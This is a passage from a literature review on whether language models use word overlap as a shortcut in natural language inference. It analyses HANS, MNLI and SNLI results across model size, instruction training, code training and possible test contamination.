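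Madaan and colleagues then trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens each. With four demonstrations, the smaller one never rose above chance on HANS during training. The released Llama 3.1 model of the same size did better, and they infer that a model this small improves only late in pre-training. However, they used their own mixture of training text, so the length of training may not be the only reason for the difference. They also searched the training text for strings of eight tokens from HANS and found almost none, so memorised test items probably do not explain the gains.

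HANS scores rose unevenly during training. Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 if the score rises from each saved version to the next. For HANS accuracy, tau was 0.32 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger one, compared with 0.34 and 0.77 for MNLI. Either of two versions saved a short time apart could therefore score higher on HANS.

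*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used Madaan and colleagues' prompt and demonstrations with the instruction-trained, 1-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. The model scored 52.3% on HANS. The researchers then looked to the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) that help the model link a word to a distant gap, as in "the actor who the judge paid". Multiplying the activity of these heads by 1.5 raised accuracy to 54.9%. The 2.6-point gain is small, but it suggests that some of the grammar is present in the model and has little influence on its answers.

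Neither study splits its HANS scores by label, so some of the improvement with size in Madaan and colleagues' test could come from a weaker preference for one label. Recent work on other inferences suggests that such a preference does change with size. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) measured models' fixed preference for "Yes" or "No". The preference tended to shrink with size in Qwen 3 (rank correlation −0.89), Gemma 3 (−0.60) and Gemma 4 (−0.40), and to grow in DeepSeek-R1 (+0.50), but it did not change steadily in any family.

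Accuracy does not always rise with model size. *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (2025) tested inferences about tense in Chinese and Japanese. On the Chinese items, Llama improved from 37.3% at 8 billion parameters to 75.8% at 70 billion, while the larger versions of Qwen3 and Swallow did worse than the smaller ones.

### Size and longer training in fine-tuned models

Before few-shot prompting became the usual method, results from fine-tuned models already gave reason to expect larger models to do better. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The base versions have roughly 110 million weights and the large ones roughly 355 million. The table gives medians over six runs, with arrows showing the change from one pass through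 the training data to six. The balanced accuracies are calculated from those medians.

| Model | Entailment right | Non-entailment right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 59.4 → 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 54.6 → 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 90.6 → 96.0 |

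Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on overlap as accuracy on entailment items minus accuracy on non-entailment items. A model that guessed at random would score zero, the best possible value, so a lower score does not always mean a better model. BERT-base's score fell from 93.7 to 18.5 as the model moved towards guessing. It no longer accepted nearly every hypothesis, but it had not learned which ones to accept. The other three models did learn to tell the items apart, and size helped at both stages of training. MNLI accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points between the first pass and the sixth, so it reflected little of this change.

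The researchers trace the advantage of size to pre-training. They compared how well the models predicted words in the most and least probable fifths of 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles. BERT-large's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 4% lower than BERT-base's on the probable sentences and 15% lower on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the figures were 8% and 33%. The researchers suggest that larger models learn better from rare cases, such as the few MNLI pairs in which overlap gives the wrong answer. A prompted model may never see such a pair in its demonstrations, so this advantage would have to come from its pre-training text.

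Newer models still use the word-overlap shortcut when fine-tuned on little data. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% and 45.1% of HANS non-entailment items right. Adding short written principles about the task as a training signal raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%, and also raised overall HANS accuracy.

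### Instruction training and human feedback

Some of the pairs of models that Mueller and colleagues tested differ little or not at all in size, so comparing the models within those pairs is more useful for studying the effects of training. Between families, size is a poor guide to accuracy. PaLM has nearly eight times as many weights as Llama 2, but when the models did not write out their reasoning, PaLM's balanced accuracy, averaged over the three kinds of overlap, was 79% and Llama 2's was 81%. Llama 2 was trained on about two and a half times as much text as PaLM.

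The table gives balanced accuracy for pairs of models in which the second is a further-trained version or close relative of the first. All models answered without written reasoning. With 100 items per label, differences of up to about 5 points on lexical overlap and 7 on the copied kinds could be due to chance.

| Models | Main known difference | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
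| PaLM → Flan-PaLM | Instruction training | 95.5 → 88.5 | 78.0 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 51.5 |
| code-davinci-002 → text-davinci-002 | Instruction training | 90.0 → 91.0 | 84.5 → 76.5 | 85.0 → 76.0 |
| text-davinci-002 → text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 91.0 → 97.5 | 76.5 → 75.0 | 76.0 → 78.5 |
| Llama 2 → CodeLlama | More code | 91.5 → 88.0 | 88.0 → 75.5 | 63.0 → 73.0 |

Instruction training fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM did worse than PaLM on all three kinds of overlap, by margins too large to be chance. It is harder to tell whether it became worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones, because PaLM already accepted nearly every true hypothesis, so a stronger lean towards "Yes" could only lower its accuracy. On lexical overlap, PaLM's acceptance rate for true hypotheses still had a little room to rise. A model with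 the same ability to distinguish them as PaLM (the same d′) that accepted 99% of the true hypotheses, as Flan-PaLM did, would reject about 87% of the false ones, so a stronger lean alone would account for about 10 of the 19 points that Flan-PaLM lost on non-entailment items. On the copied kinds, both models accepted at least 99% of the true hypotheses, which is too close to the limit to determine whether Flan-PaLM leaned more towards "Yes" or became worse at distinguishing the items.

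Instruction training shifted the OpenAI model's bias in the opposite direction, making it less likely to answer "Yes". Text-davinci-002 got 91% of non-entailment items right, compared with 81% for code-davinci-002, but only 72% of entailment items, compared with 92%. The non-entailment score alone therefore makes it seem more robust than it was. It was also worse at telling the two kinds of item apart on subsequences, where d′ fell from 2.85 to 1.52.

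Text-davinci-003 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people prefer. Mueller and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary finding, that this may harm generalisation, mainly because the model did worse than related models at rewriting unfamiliar sentence types. The HANS results do not support this suggestion, because the main change was that the model answered "Yes" more often. On subsequence and constituent items, average accuracy fell from 87% to 56% for non-entailment but rose from 66% to 98% for entailment, so balanced accuracy hardly changed. On lexical overlap items, balanced accuracy rose.

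OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, which builds on text-davinci-003's methods and is tuned for chat, did far worse. Its balanced accuracy was 81.5% on lexical overlap and about 50% on both copied kinds. Chat training might be responsible, but OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size or training data, so the model could also be smaller or trained on different text.

The same gap in knowledge affects every comparison with an OpenAI model. The names and order of release suggest that one step of training separates text-davinci-002 from text-davinci-003, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also changed the data. Even when the training method is public, the choice of training tasks matters. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that directly comparing a base model given a few demonstrations with an instruction-trained model is unfair, because the latter may have trained on other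 inference tasks. Such training would normally help, but on HANS it could also hurt, since BERT acquired the shortcut by training on MNLI.

The prompt can also change whether a base model or its instruction-trained version scores higher. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that base models beat their instruction-trained versions on a set of school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for reasoning but included no demonstrations. The gap reached 33 points for Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. With demonstrations, the instruction-trained models matched or beat the base models. Mueller and colleagues used one set of eight demonstrations on HANS, so their rankings may not hold for other prompts.

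### Training on code

Mueller and colleagues' main claim about training data is that models trained on code generalise better. Their evidence comes from the sentence-rewriting tasks, and they report no significant advantage on HANS. CodeLlama did worse than Llama 2 on subsequences and better on constituents, with no clear difference on lexical overlap. The two models also differed in more than code training. The CodeLlama model had 34 billion weights instead of 70 billion and had received instruction training, and the researchers rounded Llama 2's weights to four bits to fit it on one processor.

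In the study, code-davinci-002 had the highest average balanced accuracy, 86.5%, while GPT-4 averaged 80.5%. An estimated 20% of code-davinci-002's training text was code, which could explain its higher accuracy. However, it was also the only OpenAI model in the test listed without any further training, and later related models were trained on code too.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, isolated the effect of code by training their own models, each with 374 million weights. In one series, they replaced up to 90% of the ordinary text with code, keeping the total at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added as many as 132 billion tokens of code. They trained five copies of the model on each mixture, then fine-tuned them on several tasks.

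Petty and colleagues found that training on more code helped models translate sentences into logical formulas, which resemble code. It made them worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, even when the amount of ordinary text stayed the same. In that setup, models trained on the same total amount of text, none of it code, also did better on the harder passive sentences. The passive task is closer than the logic task to HANS, which also tests passives. But these models were far smaller than CodeLlama, and Petty and colleagues fine-tuned them for the task, so a large prompted model could still benefit from code.

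## Overlap in tests other than HANS

Most of the evidence so far comes from HANS, whose sentences are short, artificial and limited to 30 constructions. A model may fail on them because it relies on word overlap, or because sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced" were rare in its training data. Tests on other text help tell these causes apart.

### The same models on ordinary sentences

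Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, fine-tuned two models on MNLI and tested each on two sets of high-overlap pairs. One set was HANS. The other consisted of pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. The table gives the percentage of items each model got right.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI, entailment | MNLI, non-entailment |
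|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

On HANS, RoBERTa-large seems to have a serious overlap problem. On MNLI it seems to have almost none.

Joshi and colleagues explain the difference with two probabilities that relate a feature of the text to a label:

probability of necessity = chance that the label would change if the feature were different, among items that have both the feature and the label

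probability of sufficiency = chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among items that have neither

Overlap has a high probability of necessity for entailment, meaning that replacing a shared word usually breaks the entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The actor paid the guard". Even a perfect model's answers should therefore change when the overlapping words change. To test whether a model treats overlap as sufficient, a researcher has to keep the overlap and change the label, which means changing something else in the sentence. HANS does this with passives, "probably" and other features that are rare in MNLI, so a model may fail because it handles those features poorly.

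The argument is sound, but the two sets also differ in overlap. Every HANS hypothesis has full overlap with its premise, while the MNLI set includes pairs in which one word differs. This difference matters because the models that Rajaee and colleagues tested on SNLI failed on most non-entailment pairs only when overlap was full. These full-overlap pairs come from ordinary image captions, such as the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" with the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug".

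Both models did worse on these ordinary full-overlap sentence pairs than on HANS non-entailment items. BERT got 13.3% of the pairs right, compared with 29.3% of the HANS items, and RoBERTa-base got 17.6%, compared with 48.2%. Some of the SNLI labels are probably wrong, since Rajaee and colleagues warn that the corpus is noisy, especially in rare groups like this one. Even so, unfamiliar constructions are unlikely to be the main reason these two models failed on HANS. They still matter for individual HANS subcases, whose scores vary far too much for overlap alone to explain.

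### Crossing overlap with the label

A test that isolates overlap needs high-overlap and low-overlap items for both labels. Ideally, only the wording differs between the two levels of overlap, as in these invented items:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact that the pilot resigned upset the nurse. | The pilot resigned. | Entailment | 1 |
| The rumor that the pilot resigned upset the nurse. | The pilot resigned. | Non-entailment | 1 |
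| The fact that the pilot resigned upset the nurse. | An aviator quit. | Entailment | 0 |
| The rumor that the pilot resigned upset the nurse. | An aviator quit. | Non-entailment | 0 |

The two hypotheses mean nearly the same thing, so a model that ignored word overlap should treat them alike. The model must have learned that an aviator is a pilot, but this is equally necessary for both labels.

The table shows results for three hypothetical models on a test of this kind, with equal numbers of items in each of the four groups. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of items labeled correctly in each group, and the last two give the percentage of all items at each level of overlap that the model labels "entailment".

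| Model | High overlap, entailment | High overlap, non-entailment | Low overlap, entailment | Low overlap, non-entailment | "Entailment" answers, high overlap | "Entailment" answers, low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Y | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 70 | 30 |
| Z | 90 | 50 | 74 | 74 | 70 | 50 |

The first two columns correspond to HANS, and the models have identical figures there. Model X answers "entailment" 70% of the time whatever the overlap, so it favors that label but does not rely on overlap. When overlap is high, Model Y answers "entailment" 40 points more often and Model Z 20 points more often. The d′ is about 1.28 for every model at both overlap levels, so the models are about equally good at telling the labels apart.

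The data establish the 40-point difference in Model Y's result, but they fit two descriptions of it equally well. The model may have no general lean, with overlap pushing its answers both ways, or it may lean towards "non-entailment", with high overlap overriding this.

### Low overlap and the reverse error

Rajaee and colleagues used a design close to this one, sorting all of SNLI into seven levels of overlap and scoring each label separately. The table gives the percentage of items their fine-tuned models got right, along with d′ and c calculated from BERT's scores.

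| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | BERT d′ | BERT c | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 1.96 | +0.69 | 77.2 | 93.6 |
| Above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 1.98 | +0.85 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 2.03 | +0.64 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 2.05 | +0.37 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 2.13 | +0.02 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
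| 0.8 to just under 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 2.42 | −0.26 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 1.64 | −1.93 | 99.7 | 17.6 |

At low overlap, the models make the reverse error and reject hypotheses that do follow. When hypotheses shared a few words with the premise, BERT wrongly rejected 44.5% of the entailed ones and wrongly accepted only 3.3% of the non-entailed ones. As overlap increases but remains below full, BERT's d′ (its ability to separate the labels) hardly changes, while its c (its reluctance to answer "entailment") falls almost steadily.

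This is still a correlation, because pairs with different overlap also differ in content. Low-overlap entailments may simply be harder to recognize than low-overlap non-entailments. For example, it takes several steps to see that "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" entails "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game", but it is easy to see that "The lady is cooking dinner" does not follow from a sentence about a woman in a garden. Rewriting the same pairs with fewer shared words gives better evidence. When Ravuru and Srivastava did this, fine-tuned models became less likely to answer "entailment".

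The reverse error also matters when judging training methods meant to reduce the overlap shortcut. Rajaee and colleagues tried three. The one that helped BERT most on HANS non-entailment items raised its score there from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered its score on entailment items from 98.5% to 71.6%. None of the three did much to reduce the reverse error on low-overlap pairs, so a method can improve a model's HANS score without fixing this error.

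To find out where the shortcut comes from, Rajaee and colleagues tested BERT before training it on the task, using the same kind of fill-in-the-blank prompt as Utama and colleagues. They then fine-tuned BERT on small sets of examples, which they call few-shot learning. In a second series, they balanced the training sets across four levels of overlap. The table gives the percentage accuracy on HANS entailment items, then on non-entailment items.

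| Size of training set (K) | Ordinary examples | Balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5 / 53.1 | |
| 16 | 73.2 / 34.4 | 95.6 / 9.3 |
| 32 | 98.3 / 3.3 | 82.2 / 21.5 |
| 64 | 99.4 / 1.1 | 69.8 / 35.1 |
| 512 | 100 / 0.1 | 86.8 / 15.8 |

Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the shortcut comes from training on the task and not from pre-training, but the second claim is doubtful. Before training on the task, BERT scored 42.0% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, and a shortcut is hard to detect in a model that can barely do the task. The pre-trained GPT-3 model davinci did show the shortcut when either overlap or entailment could equally well explain the labels in its demonstrations.

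Balancing the examples mostly weakened BERT's bias towards "entailment", except with the smallest set, where scores varied widely between runs. BERT still did not learn to solve the items, since balanced accuracy never exceeded 52.5%. The small-sample experiments did not include a separate low-overlap test, so they do not show whether the reverse error appears as quickly.

### Changes of wording in prompted models

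Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, report that word overlap and sentence length affect prompted models more than metaphor does. They tested seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on five inference datasets that contain metaphors. They used another language model, Command R+, to rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally so they could compare the two versions.

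Without demonstrations, the smaller models scored close to chance. Two demonstrations, one for each label, helped them considerably. The table covers Qwen2.5-72B, the best model, with a prompt containing examples and a detailed explanation of the task. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri call this prompt chain-of-thought, but they limited the output to five tokens, so the model could not write out any reasoning. The arrows in the table lead from the original sentences to the literal paraphrases. The study measures overlap by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence into the other. A larger distance means less overlap.

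| Dataset | Accuracy | Edit distance | Words or word pieces per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% → 88.6% | 6 → 24 | 7.3 → 8.1 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% → 87.6% | 12 → 35 | 9.1 → 9.7 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% → 86.7% | 24 → 37 | 8.7 → 9.9 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% → 80.6% | 27 → 36 | 7.0 → 7.6 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% → 88.6% | 101 → 108 | 16.0 → 16.7 |

Accuracy fell on all five datasets as the edit distance and the length rose, by 4.3 points on average. The pattern is weaker across datasets. Meta4XNLI has by far the longest sentences and the largest edit distance, but the model did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA.

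Edit distance is also a poor measure of overlap, because it grows with length and depends on word order. "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" are ten character edits apart, although they contain the same words.

The paraphrases also changed the meaning. One premise described a woman as Chanel's muse for seven years, and the paraphrase described her as a model for the company. The hypothesis "She was Chanel's muse" no longer followed, but the test kept the old label and counted the model's correct rejection as an error.

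Some of the printed errors are the opposite of what the overlap shortcut would produce. Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected "And they felt the carpet rising, rising" when the premise was "And they felt it rising, rising". It wrongly accepted the same hypothesis after the premise became "They experienced the sensation of something increasing in height". The model moved towards "entailment" even though the overlap fell. Perhaps the shared words had made it easier to detect that the hypothesis added a carpet. The study does not split its accuracies by label, so it cannot show how common such cases are. It is good evidence that wording affects a few-shot model, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model uses overlap as a shortcut.

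Researchers can also try to remove the overlap cue from a test. For *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write sentence pairs about the cultures of eight Southeast Asian countries. They discarded or rewrote pairs that two simple systems could label. One of these systems used only information about which words occurred. Native speakers checked the results. The 1,443 pairs that passed without rewriting form the normal set, and 717 rewritten pairs form the hard set.

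Chomphooyod and colleagues then measured how well overlap alone predicts the label. Their baseline assigns "entailment" to the highest overlap, "contradiction" to the middle range and "neutral" to the lowest. The table compares its F1 scores with those of two models that they tested without demonstrations on the English version. F1 combines how many of a label's items a system finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label.

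| System | Unfiltered pairs | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap only | 57.0 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | | 89.1 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | | 89.7 | 74.9 |

Filtering removed only a little of the overlap cue from the normal set but much more from the hard set. Both language models did worse on the hard set, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of overlap because the hard pairs are also longer, require more cultural knowledge and have a different mix of labels. A baseline that used only the hypothesis's length did better on the hard set, scoring 54.0 against 39.0 on the normal set. The results do show that both language models can correctly label most of the hard pairs, where overlap is a poor guide.

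SEA-NLI provides little evidence about few-shot prompting because it included demonstrations only in a prompt that also asked for written reasoning. Adding the demonstrations changed the F1 of two 27-billion-parameter models by less than one point.

The study does describe something like the reverse error, in which models often answered "neutral" when the hypothesis used different words from the premise. Without written reasoning, one Gemma-based model gave that answer to 145 English contradictions and 23 entailments. Only the 23 would count as errors under the two-label scheme of HANS, so this is mostly a different problem from the one Rajaee and colleagues found.

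A more controlled comparison looks inside the model. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. At each layer of a model, they turned every sentence into a list of numbers and measured the distances between these lists. The model succeeds on a group if

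distance(original, paraphrase) < the smaller of distance(original, distractor) and distance(paraphrase, distractor)

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 failed at every depth, though less often in the later layers. Instruction training made little difference in the first half of the network but helped in the second half. Even models trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together had trouble when the distractor changed only a property or a relation, such as who did what to whom. HANS tests this same distinction by swapping subject and object.

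Rizwan and colleagues did not ask the models for inference judgments or give them demonstrations. Compressing a sentence into a single vector can lose distinctions that a prompted model could still use, because it has access to the individual words when it answers. Several prompted models reject nearly all swapped hypotheses on HANS. The study makes it plausible that shared words make a model represent sentences as more similar, but it doesn't show how often this leads to wrong "entailment" answers.

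### Shortcuts in current models

Scores for GPT-4 from 2023 are a poor basis for predicting what newer models do. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight models, among them Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, for related shortcuts. They deleted words from the test items and measured how much of each model's performance remained:

share kept = (accuracy after deletion − chance) ÷ (accuracy before deletion − chance)

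When all nouns were deleted from the text, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their performance on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI, which is deliberately difficult. Much of MNLI can evidently be solved from cues that remain, such as "not" in a hypothesis that contradicts its premise. Adding five demonstrations barely changed the share kept on MNLI, which went from 68% to 67% for the smaller of two OLMo 3 models and from 70% to 72% for the larger.

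To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also made 368 new items. Most came in two styles, one modelled on MNLI and one that avoided the best-known cues in the hypothesis. All eight models kept more of their performance without nouns on the MNLI-style items than on the items that avoided the cues. When the items that avoided the cues were left intact, the models got 93% to 98% of them right, so they could do the inference without those cues.

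Deleting nouns also changes the overlap, so the experiment does not measure reliance on overlap. For example, a sentence about two men reaching for a basketball and one about two women doing so become identical without their nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis leave open whether overlap helps explain some models' results. High accuracy on the new items is encouraging, but a model could reach it and still accept too many hypotheses copied from their premises.

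### Whether models have already seen HANS

HANS has been public since 2019, so newer models' training text may include it. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study of a commonsense test, describes degrees of such contamination, from general information about a benchmark to its labelled items. Even limited exposure could help on HANS, because all the items in a subcase have the same label. A model that had learned 30 templates and their answers would label every item correctly. *WinoWhat* also notes that memorisation increases with model size, so exposure could explain some of the advantage of larger models on HANS.

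Contamination is a concern mainly for high scores. In 2023, GPT-4 failed on half of the copied non-entailment items, which a model that had memorised the answers would not have done.

Searching a model's training text for HANS items gives only limited evidence of whether the model saw them. Madaan and colleagues found almost no matching strings of eight tokens in theirs, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But a sentence such as "The judge called the lawyer" is too short to produce a match of that length, and even if it were found, it could have come from a source other than HANS. Because short matches are ambiguous in this way, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ignored those of fewer than 13 words, a limit that would exclude most HANS sentences. A search for exact strings would also miss a paper that explains the templates with different examples.

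New constructions offer a better test. Training on HANS-like items raised BERT's score to nearly 100%, but McCoy and colleagues considered that it might only have memorised the templates, so they retrained it without some subcases and tested it on those. Researchers can't remove HANS from the training text of a finished commercial model, but they can write constructions that weren't in any test when the model was trained.

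Putting new nouns and verbs into the old templates would detect only memorised sentences, so a test also needs new constructions, like the one in the items about the fact and the rumor. Another possible pair is "Once the pilot slept, the nurse left", which entails "The pilot slept", and "Had the pilot slept, the nurse would have left", which does not. Using both labels for similar sentences prevents a model from succeeding by answering "not entailed" whenever a sentence looks like a trick.

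A lower score on the new items could mean that they are harder, so people should take both tests as well:

estimated effect of exposure = (model's score on HANS − its score on new items) − (people's score on HANS − their score on new items)

If a model scored 95% on HANS and 75% on the new items, while people scored 80% and 74%, the estimated effect of exposure would be 20 − 6 = 14 points. This estimate is uncertain because some constructions may be harder for models than for people for reasons unrelated to exposure. Adding constructions would help more than adding sentences to each one, since a few unusual constructions can shift the average considerably.

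To avoid testing models on text they had seen in training, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took the premises for their new items from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and dropped any that shared a 13-word string with a large public training collection. Two language models that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses. Volunteers then labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept the items private until publication. An overlap test could follow the same steps and include both high-overlap and low-overlap hypotheses for each label.
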